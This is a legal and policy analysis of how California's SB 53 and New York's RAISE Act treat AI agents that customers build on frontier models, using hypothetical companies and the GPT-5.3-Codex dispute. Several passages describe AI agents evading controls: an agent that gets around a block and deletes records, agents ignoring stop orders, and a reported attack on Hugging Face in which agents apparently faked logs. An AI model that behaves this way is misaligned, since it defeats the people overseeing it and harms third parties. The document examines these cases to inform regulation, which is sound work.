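A state may struggle to find out that a developer has broken a promise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Agent builders could also report violations. Tiller would know if Larkfield had left its account open after a break-in, but it would have little reason to complain.

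### What the documents must contain

Both states require the same ten topics. These five matter most for agents:

- how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, the points at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies mitigations once a model reaches a threshold
- how it reviews the tests and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
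- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

None of the ten mentions customers' scaffolds, tools or agents. A developer still could not safely leave customers out, because catastrophic risk can come from a customer's agent. If Larkfield wrote only about experiments in its own laboratory, a state could argue that it had not published a compliant document. It is unclear how much a developer must write about customers. New York has a better case than California against a vague document because its law's wording is more demanding.

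Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Larkfield might redact the exact signs of hacking that its software looks for, since criminals could use them to avoid detection. It would generally have to describe and justify the redaction, and it would have to keep the full text for five years.

The transparency report is a more natural place to mention agents than the safety framework, because it covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. The report only has to include "generally applicable" restrictions, so special terms for a single customer can stay private. A restriction in the report binds a customer only if the developer also puts it in the customer's contract.

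A developer risks legal action if it publishes a restriction it doesn't intend to follow. Suppose Larkfield reports that nobody may use its model to run a power grid without a human operator, then helps a utility do that. A state could call the report materially misleading about how Larkfield manages catastrophic risk. The same rule covers a claim such as "we monitor all use of our models for cyberattacks" if some customers run downloaded copies that Larkfield cannot see. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might not cover an employee's honest but careless guess.

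### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for complying with the law and another that they describe as going further. OpenAI's compliance document is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Its older *Preparedness Framework* remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, according to the company's announcement. Anthropic's compliance document is its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, first published in December 2025. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework".

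OpenAI's legal document discusses scaffolds as part of its approach to testing. Better scaffolding can bring out abilities that a test missed, so OpenAI treats a single round of test results as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". If a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, for instance, OpenAI would assume that someone with a better scaffold could get it to solve more. The person with the better scaffold could be a customer, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

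Some of OpenAI's risk tiers also describe agents. A model reaches the top tier for hacking if, when given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". The top tier for biology includes a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can make a dangerous biological agent by itself. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, the risk closest to Dorsey's problems, are mostly "exploratory", and the company warns that they may change substantially.

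After release, OpenAI relies on software that flags suspicious use, human review and investigations. It also looks for incidents in users' complaints, press reports and activity outside its own platform, so it could learn of a customer's accident that way. Its firmest promise is that it will not deploy a model without further mitigations if the remaining risk is above the level OpenAI itself decides is acceptable.

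One of OpenAI's promises could apply to a customer's new scaffold. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples include a change in "the model's use" that materially increases risk. The promise covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI sells many of the same models in Europe and America. California could also try to enforce the promise, because it appears in the document that OpenAI has named as its California framework.

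According to Anthropic's summary, its compliance framework covers hacking, weapons, AI sabotage, and loss of control over AI. The summary also mentions capability tiers and a process for responding to safety incidents, but not scaffolds or customers' agents.

Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments says the company updates its usage policy and detection software based on how people use its models. It also restricts hacking-related uses, from writing ransomware to searching for software flaws, and lets security professionals apply for access to some models for legitimate work. If Tiller started selling an agent that searched for flaws, it might need that approval before its product would work. But a state could not treat a lapse in these practices as a breach of the compliance framework unless the framework contained the same promise.

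Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* is specifically about agents, including those that many companies build on Anthropic's models. One example is an agent at the financial company Block that lets non-technical staff query the company's data. Anthropic names a different document as its SB 53 framework, so the principles in this one are probably not enforceable in the same way.

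### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, and the passages it reproduces show that a promise about customers can depend heavily on a few words.

Google DeepMind's framework refers to "post-market monitoring", which means watching a model after its release. Version 2.0 listed what this monitoring would draw on, but version 3.0 dropped the list. Without the list, a state would find it harder to prove that the company had monitored customers too little. Version 3.0 also allowed Google DeepMind to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from models competitors already offer. If customers could already build an equally dangerous hacking agent on a rival's model, that could weigh in favor of release.

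Meta's current framework, version 2, sets a stricter test for models that may have crossed its "high" risk threshold. If tests run before mitigations suggest that a model has done so, Meta will not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that its mitigations can withstand attack. This matters most if Meta publishes the model's weights, because a downloaded copy has only the safeguards built in by training, and further training can weaken those.

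xAI used to have a numerical limit. In December 2025 its framework required a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. A model could lie in 49 out of 100 cases and still pass, but outsiders could at least repeat the test. In June 2026 the company replaced the limit with general criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

| Developer | Wording closest to customers' agents | What the developer leaves open |
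|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test results are a minimum, because scaffolds improve; monitoring continues after launch | What level of risk is acceptable; any specific check on customers' scaffolds |
| Anthropic | Tiers for hacking, sabotage and loss of control; a process for incidents | How far the monitoring on its voluntary page is also a legal commitment |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | "Post-market monitoring" | What the monitoring draws on |
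| Meta | High-risk models need strong evidence that mitigations withstand attack | How much evidence is "strong" |
| xAI | Criteria for accepting each risk | Any numerical limit on dishonesty like the one it dropped |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its own framework under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model made for coding agents that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging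 safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

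Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before releasing a model.

A court would first have to decide how to read an unclear promise. In contract law, judges often interpret ambiguous words against the party that wrote them, which would hurt OpenAI. When a state seeks a penalty, judges may instead interpret them in the defendant's favor, because people should know in advance what the law forbids. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, but that rule applies to the act and not to a company's own document.

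The argument about autonomy also depends on the scaffold. A model that loses track of a task after an hour in OpenAI's tests might continue for a day in a customer's scaffold that saves its notes and restarts it after errors. Under the approach OpenAI published three months later, a test score shows only the minimum a model can do, so a low score is a weaker reason to leave out a safeguard.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan, and no penalty or court ruling over the release is publicly known. OpenAI has since changed its framework. The version published in May has no rule requiring particular safeguards for models with high hacking ability, so a watchdog would find it harder to make the same accusation under that version.

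The Midas Project could argue that OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* still binds the company. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and the older document arguably fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI could answer that the act requires one framework covering all ten topics, that it has clearly identified that framework, and that the older document has a different purpose. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an agent shut down a hospital network and killed 60 people, the harm would fall below that threshold but above the one in SB 53.

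OpenAI's answer seems to fit the wording better, and by the same reasoning, the duty to comply would not cover Anthropic's voluntary policy. The ban on false statements is broader and covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

### Can a developer simply promise less?

A developer can weaken its published framework, within limits. Suppose Larkfield, a developer, has promised to suspend accounts within 24 hours, finds that it cannot, and changes its framework to read "we suspend accounts where appropriate." Neither state has to approve the change, but Larkfield must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material, a term neither act defines. It also remains liable for breaking the old promise while it was in force.

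The 30 days would let Larkfield loosen a rule on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish the new rule on March 31. Until then, customers and officials would be reading a promise the company had already dropped. A state could argue that Larkfield must comply with the framework it has published, or that leaving the old text online was misleading. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the acts don't settle the point.

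Zhu's findings cast doubt on Anthropic's argument, made before SB 53 took effect, that the law would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Across twelve revisions, 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, but did not make clear 64% of the significant changes in them. That figure includes cases where the explanation mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. When Zhu excluded those cases, it fell to 30%. Developers left 70% of weakened commitments unclear, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

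The 75% figure leaves out new commitments. When the 173 that developers added are included, just under half of the significant changes were for the worse. Many of the changes predate SB 53 or concern voluntary policies, so they show how developers tend to revise their promises, not how often anyone has broken the law. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgments.

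There is little evidence so far that the duty to justify changes has made them easier to follow. The share of unclear changes was 60% in the three explained revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterward, though Zhu considers these too few revisions to show cause and effect. Zhu found no explanation for xAI's revision of June 30, 2026, which contained 44 significant changes. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, but SB 53 required the company to publish a justification by July 30 if the revision was a material modification.

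The law may encourage developers to narrow their frameworks somewhat. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations" in its list of changes. Once a broken promise can lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers have good reason to remove any promise beyond the legal minimum. The ban on misleading statements adds to this incentive, since a modest promise is easier to describe accurately.

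Vague wording has a similar effect even when the framework isn't revised. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, a statement it could hardly violate. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that the fuller frameworks from the leading companies have "weak teeth". It found that they still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

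The acts prevent the most extreme form of narrowing. A large developer cannot withdraw its framework, drop one of the ten topics, or claim to follow a rule that it ignores. For smaller changes, Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide much of this information. When Anthropic published one for a revision of its voluntary policy, the copy showed all five significant changes, while the company's written summaries left two unclear. Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, which had 86.

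## Why do the laws stop at the model's developer?

Neither California's vetoed 2024 bill nor the 2025 drafts of the two acts put a duty on a company merely for building or running an agent. These earlier texts made the model's developer responsible for more of what customers' agents did, but lawmakers later reduced those duties, partly to satisfy industry and the governors. Lawmakers explained why they spared small companies, but said much less about why they left out agent companies of every size.

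### California's 2024 bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered "derivatives" of those models, including any copy "combined with other software", which describes an agent. Its definition of a "post-training modification" included giving a model access to tools or data, which comes close to describing a scaffold.

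Tiller's agent would therefore have been a derivative of Larkfield's model, but Larkfield would have had the duties. It would have had to test for the risks of such modifications and take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in certain ways. Larkfield would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it, which might have helped a victim who didn't know whose model an agent used.

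Tiller could have become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. At $3 per chip-hour, that much training would cost about $37 million, so Tiller's $12,000 job would have fallen far short. The rule would have applied to a company that did this much training on a covered model, but under the narrow reading of the enacted laws, that company is not a frontier developer.

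Unlike the enacted acts, the bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to a customer in exchange for access to the model. For example, Larkfield could not have made Tiller agree to pay Larkfield's penalties.

### New York's bill as passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also placed its duties on developers, specifically those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such training. A developer had to describe how it tested whether its model could be combined with other software, or evade the control of "its large developer or user", in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. It could not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

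Two definitions were broader than the current ones. "Deploy" included simply using a frontier model, so Dorsey would have counted as deploying one, although it would still have had no duties. Under the other definition, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the developer's duties, as Tiller would have if it had bought Larkfield's model. The current wording seems to leave such a buyer out.

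Legislators had already narrowed the bill before passing it. An earlier version from the New York State Senate required yearly audits, protected whistleblowers and voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers. It also made a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person if the developer's activities had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed made the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

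Some descriptions of New York's bill mix up its two prints. In its July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called audits arguably the most significant difference between the two states' bills, but it cited the earlier print of New York's. The print that passed has no audit requirement.

### What lawmakers dropped

The table compares the two broader bills with the July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 and with the acts as now enacted.

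| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Enacted acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model combined with other software | Counts as a derivative | Developer must describe tests for added risk | Counts as deployment if the developer gives access for it | Same as July SB 53 |
| Separate threshold for fine-tuning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model acts on its own, other than at a user's request | Incident, if it increases the risk of critical harm | Incident, if it is evidence of such an increase | Not listed | Not listed |
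| Loss of control | No separate category | No separate category | Incident, if it causes injury, death or financial or property damage | Incident, if it causes injury or death |
| Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Banned | Banned | Developer must explain its decision | No ban |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | Not yet set | $1 million; in New York, $3 million for later violations |

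SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Training Larkfield's 500-billion-parameter model would cost about $150 million at $3 per chip-hour, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of that, or about $15 million.

### How SB 53 changed during 2025

The July 8 draft set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments described in the committee's July 16 analysis lowered it to more than 50, which widened the law. The change made no difference for ordinary agent failures, such as breaking one person's foot, because they fall far below either number.

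The same amendments added a $100 million revenue test to avoid burdening startups. They also made it a reportable incident when a model first reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds. Reports of these incidents would have warned the state about what customers' agents might soon be able to do.

The September 5 amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the September analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The amendments raised the revenue test to $500 million and dropped the planned audits and the new kind of incident. Loss of control no longer counted as an incident if it damaged only property, and deception of the developer counted only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

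The July draft of SB 53 would also have let California's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation starting in 2027. The final act instead has the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations, which the Legislature can ignore. Trade groups had objected to giving the attorney general "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was covered.

Keeping that power would not have extended the law to Tiller or Dorsey, because the draft limited it to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the attorney general found that smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required a report to the Legislature and barred the attorney general from adding them without a new law.

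### One agent failure under each version

Suppose Dorsey's agent runs on a model that Larkfield hosts, and Dorsey blocks the agent from changing the live shipping database. The agent gets around the block and deletes records. Nobody is hurt, but restoring the records costs $200,000.

| Version | Must Larkfield report it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably not | One deleted database is weak evidence of a greater risk of critical harm |
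| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Probably not | Same |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Probably yes | Loss of control caused property damage, and there was no minimum amount |
| Enacted acts | No | Nobody was injured |

The two broader bills would have covered fewer everyday failures than their wording suggests. Nobody asked the agent to delete the records, so it acted "other than at the request of a user", but the incident also had to indicate a larger danger. It did not meet that second condition, but it would have if the agent had used a method that also worked against power companies' control systems. Larkfield would then have had 72 hours to report the incident, even though the loss was only $200,000.

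Unlike the enacted acts, SB 1047 would have limited a developer's reporting duty to incidents affecting the covered model itself or derivatives "controlled by the developer". If Tiller had downloaded the model and run it on its own machines, Larkfield probably would not have had to report what Tiller's agent did under SB 1047.

The September cuts may also have decided whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It was unclear whether the attack fell under the deception category, mainly because that category required a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk. The July 8 draft had no such requirement. Under that draft, OpenAI would have had to report the attack if the agents deceived it to get around its controls, as the faked logs suggest, unless the exception for evaluations applied.

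Some of the cuts were defensible. With no minimum loss, a developer might have had to report an agent that escaped its controls and caused $40 in property damage. But lawmakers could have set a minimum, such as $1 million, instead of removing property damage altogether.

### The reasons on record

In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and warns that their models may one day require further legislation. Both findings are about companies that make models, so they explain why a small laboratory has few duties or none, but not why a shipping company with $5 billion in revenue has none when it runs thousands of agents.

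Governor Gavin Newsom convened an expert group after vetoing SB 1047, and its June 2025 report comes closest to explaining why the laws leave out agent companies. The report, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Its example was a system in which model developers must report incidents and "downstream users" may choose to. SB 53 follows that design, and New York later adopted it too.

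In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that reporting downstream incidents was "infeasible" for a developer that did not control the system involved. They also asked lawmakers to say that the original developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. Lawmakers didn't add that exemption, but they also didn't give the downstream company any duties.

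Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, supported it. The company wrote that the bill was right to focus on large companies developing the most powerful systems and to exempt smaller ones that were less likely to build them. It also argued that common rules would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back their safety programs. A covered company therefore has a commercial reason to want its competitors covered, but no similar reason to want rules for its customers.

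In New York, the decisive negotiation took place after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul has often used "chapter amendments", in which a governor signs a bill after legislators agree to change it later (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The amendments to the RAISE Act replaced much of its text with California's wording, according to MultiState. They also removed the testing clause and the incident category for autonomous behavior.

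The stated aim of matching California explains these changes better than any finding about agents. The findings in the New York State Senate's amending bill state that safety will depend "in part" on frontier developers taking due care, but don't specify who is responsible for the rest.

### The case for stopping at the developer

There are few enough frontier developers for a state office to study each one's safety plan closely. Brookings counts five to eight covered companies. Far more companies use agents. If 20,000 companies in California ran agents and an official spent two hours reading a safety plan from each, the reading would take one person about 20 years.

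This is a good argument against requiring a safety plan from Dorsey, but a weaker one against requiring it to report a serious injury. Employers of all sizes already report certain workplace injuries to the government, and most rarely have one to report. A similar rule for agents could apply to thousands of companies and still produce a manageable number of reports.

Developers also know the most about their models. Newsom's expert group wrote that frontier laboratories have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. Larkfield can afford specialists who test whether its model can break into a power company, while Tiller, with forty employees, probably cannot. But Larkfield cannot learn from these tests what a particular customer lets the model do, for example that Dorsey has given the agent an unlimited payment account.

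A developer can also reach every agent that uses its hosted model with one correction. If 5,000 companies use Larkfield's model and the model tends to ignore orders to stop, Larkfield can retrain it once, which is far easier than persuading 5,000 companies to write their own safeguards. But the acts don't require Larkfield to retrain the model, and retraining wouldn't change copies that customers have already downloaded or fix a stop button that Tiller built badly.

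Finally, ordinary law still applies to agent companies, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Lawsuits are less useful for spotting a pattern early. If agents at 30 companies ignore stop commands and only three victims sue, perhaps nobody outside those companies will connect the cases.

### The case for covering agent companies

Many of the decisions that make an agent dangerous come after the developer releases the model. Tiller decides whether the agent must ask before it logs in to another company's system. Dorsey decides how much it can spend and whether anyone checks its work. A $5,000 spending limit takes almost no effort to set and could prevent a $90,000 mistake, but Larkfield may not be able to tell whether the limit exists.

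Supporters of stopping at the developer can answer that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about catastrophes, not $90,000 mistakes. For many catastrophes, the model's ability matters more than the customer's settings. A model that cannot find a flaw in a power company's network is unlikely to shut the network down by hacking, however loose the model's permissions are. Larkfield can also control some of Tiller's choices by contract.

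That answer is weaker when an agent already has legitimate access to something important. An agent that manages a hospital's servers may be able to cause a disaster without exceptional hacking skills if it has an administrator's password and nobody is monitoring it. The hospital and its software supplier control both the agent's access and its monitoring.

Newsom raised a related objection in his SB 1047 veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would have covered a large model that writes birthday cards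 but not a small one that runs hospital servers.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignores the setting in which a model is used. His objection that SB 1047 would have imposed "stringent standards" on harmless uses applies less to SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information. But SB 53 does not resolve his worry about false security, because it keeps the same threshold.

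The best argument for the threshold is that the most dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so covering those models gives the state early warning. The state may not have long to act on it, because Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was only months behind the leading models in hacking ability.

### Regulating by company or by use

Lawmakers could have set the laws' scope differently. The law firm Pillsbury saw SB 1047 as part of a wider debate over whether to regulate models and their developers or the applications and uses of AI.

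In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for basing rules on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used to train one model. Such rules could cover a company that does dangerous work without a single enormous training run. They would still mainly target leading AI laboratories, so a small agent builder like Tiller would probably not be covered.

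Newsom's expert group warned that tests based on general features of a company could miss small but influential developers, such as China's DeepSeek, and sweep in huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. A revenue test alone would treat a huge company with one trial agent like a company with thousands of them. The computing test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoids that problem but still misses the small developers.

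The other alternative is to regulate by use. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a threshold based on capabilities, "deployment context, and specific use cases" would work better than one based on computing costs. The group was objecting to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in the July 8 draft of SB 53. Its broader point still holds, because the cost of training a model is a poor guide to whether a customer will use it to book trucks or run a hospital.

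The European Union's AI Act bases some of its rules on how a system is used. For listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, it sets duties for the companies using the system as well as its provider. Those companies must assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell the provider about serious incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies using a model to report serious incidents to its developer.

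Lists of uses also fit agents imperfectly, because the same general-purpose agent can book a truck and change the settings on a warehouse's refrigeration system. Booking freight is probably not a high-risk use under the European list, so Dorsey might have no duties under that list either, even if its agent then broke into another company's computers. A rule triggered by what an agent can access, such as payment accounts or industrial controls, would fit that case better, but lawmakers would have to decide how much access should trigger it and how to exclude tools like a bakery's email assistant.

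## Who could extend or cancel these duties?

Only lawmakers clearly have the power to impose a duty on a company for building or running an agent. The state offices that administer the two acts have narrower powers, mostly over what frontier developers must report. Congress could cancel the duties in both acts. The main proposals made by early December 2026 would strengthen the rules for model developers but would not give agent companies duties of their own.

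| Body | What it can do | Could it give agent companies duties? | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Department of Technology | Recommend changes to three definitions | No | Recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
| Cal OES | Accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's | No | None set |
| California Legislature | Amend SB 53 | Yes | New session opens December 7, 2026 |
| DIGIT | Make rules under the RAISE Act and recommend amendments | Probably not | First yearly report in 2028 |
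| New York Legislature | Amend the RAISE Act | Yes | New session opens in January 2027 |
| Congress | Pass a national law and override the states | Yes | New Congress opens in January 2027 |
| The president | Tell federal agencies to challenge state laws | No | None set |

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can enact the recommendations. SB 53 doesn't require a review of the definition of "critical safety incident", so the department doesn't have to consider whether Larkfield should report an agent that escapes control without hurting anyone.

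The act also tells the department that the three definitions should cover models at the frontier of AI development and the companies that develop them. Dorsey doesn't develop models, so a recommendation to include it would go well beyond the department's task.

A lower computing threshold could still bring in a few agent companies. If the department recommended 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, and the legislature agreed, Cursor would probably become a frontier developer even on the narrow reading, because it used roughly 1.8 × 10^25 operations of its own on Composer 2. Its revenue would make it a large frontier developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro might also exceed the threshold, and any agent built on it would then use a model whose developer has a duty to report. Tiller's $12,000 tuning job would still amount to only a thousandth of the threshold.

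The department must also consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two are reasons to settle whose computing operations count when one company modifies another's model.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to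 stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

SB 53 already partly covers unreleased models, because its incident categories don't depend on whether a model is on sale. The request would add a duty to monitor and a category of incident that requires neither injury nor deception. The word "could" suggests that a break-in the developer stopped in time might also count.

Dorsey's agent would still fall outside the new rule. If it broke into a trucking company's booking system and copied confidential prices, its conduct would match OpenAI's description exactly, but it would be doing a real job with a released model. Larkfield would have to report that break-in only if lawmakers removed the rule's restriction to training and evaluation. That restriction has a practical reason, since a developer has the records of its own tests.

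Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, suggesting that OpenAI could advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down.

The Next Web reported doubts that OpenAI could get the change through before California's legislative session ended on August 31, and lawmakers do not appear to have passed it. A new bill could start in the session that opens on December 7, but an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 1, 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once if two-thirds of each house voted for it. Governor Newsom's recommendations on shutdown plans face the same timetable. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide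 whether to sign any resulting bill.

### A wider list of reportable incidents

Arnold and Llerena would change the definition of an incident. They object that a developer must now establish several disputed facts, such as whether its model was deceptive, before it has to report anything. They think reports are meant to help the government find out such facts.

At a minimum, they propose making the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if it harms nobody. They would also cover events likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced ability in biology or hacking, or showed that a safety measure had failed. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also be reportable.

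Arnold and Llerena are mainly concerned with models that developers use internally before release. Their triggers would also suit a customer's agent if lawmakers kept the present duty to report every incident "pertaining to" a developer's model:

- If Dorsey's forklift agent ignored an order to stop but hit nobody, Larkfield would have to report it as a loss of control.
- If the agent broke into a booking system through a flaw that nobody knew about, Larkfield would probably have to report the unexpected hacking ability. If it used a password from an old email, the case would be weaker.
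- If the agent misread a price and overspent by $90,000, Larkfield would probably have nothing to report.

The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports. If agents at 5,000 of Larkfield's customers each ignored one order a year, Larkfield would have to file about 14 reports a day. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize reports, so Larkfield might send a quarterly count instead. They would require only short reports for the wide category of incidents and save heavier requirements for the narrow one. In an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later.

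They also want state agencies to have the power to investigate, because officials often learn what to ask only after a serious event. If a customer's agent caused the harm, that power would need to extend beyond the developer. Tiller's logs might show why the forklift kept moving, but an agency that could question only Larkfield could not require Tiller to hand them over.

### Could DIGIT reach agent companies by rule?

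DIGIT, the New York office that administers the RAISE Act, may adopt rules to implement it. Under § 1429 of the New York State Senate's bill text, the office may also "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Examples include requiring information about what happened after a critical safety incident and requiring developers to send the office their frameworks.

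Section 1429 doesn't limit the additional requirements to frontier developers. DIGIT could argue that a rule requiring Tiller to report injuries would serve the act's purpose, since Tiller often has the best records.

The argument against such a rule is stronger. An additional requirement must be consistent with the act's "underlying purpose", and the findings describe that purpose as disclosure by frontier developers. A rule for Tiller would also have no clear penalty, because the main penalty applies only to large frontier developers. New York's courts limit how far an agency can go without the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down an agency's indoor smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to lawmakers. Deciding whether to regulate thousands of companies that use agents looks like that kind of choice.

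DIGIT could do much more through Larkfield. After the forklift accident, a rule could require Larkfield to name the agent's builder, identify the model version and explain why the agent ignored the order. Larkfield would then have good reason to require Tiller by contract to supply those facts. This is probably the easiest way for the state to get information about customers' agents without a new law.

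A rule could also define "loss of control" or clarify the registration penalty for "any person", but it could not remove the words "death or bodily injury" from the incident definition. DIGIT might try to avoid that limit by asking for a separate yearly count of agents that escaped control without hurting anyone. A developer could object that the office was rewriting a definition the legislature chose.

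California's Cal OES has no comparable general power to make rules under SB 53.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for public comment, so a rule proposed in early January 2027 could not ordinarily take effect before March. The office is still small. Governor Hochul announced the appointment of its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Staff from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services had already begun the work.

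From 2028, DIGIT's yearly report must include any amendments it recommends. California's review is limited to definitions, but DIGIT could explicitly recommend duties for companies that deploy agents. The attorney general's new AI unit will also develop policy proposals, EconoTimes reported.

### A "kill switch" and the RAISE Act 2.0

At the same September event, Hochul said New York could look into an AI "kill switch". *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) explains that this would let AI companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. It calls the announcement an about-face because Hochul had insisted on weakening the RAISE Act a year earlier. Her suggestion did not change anyone's duties.

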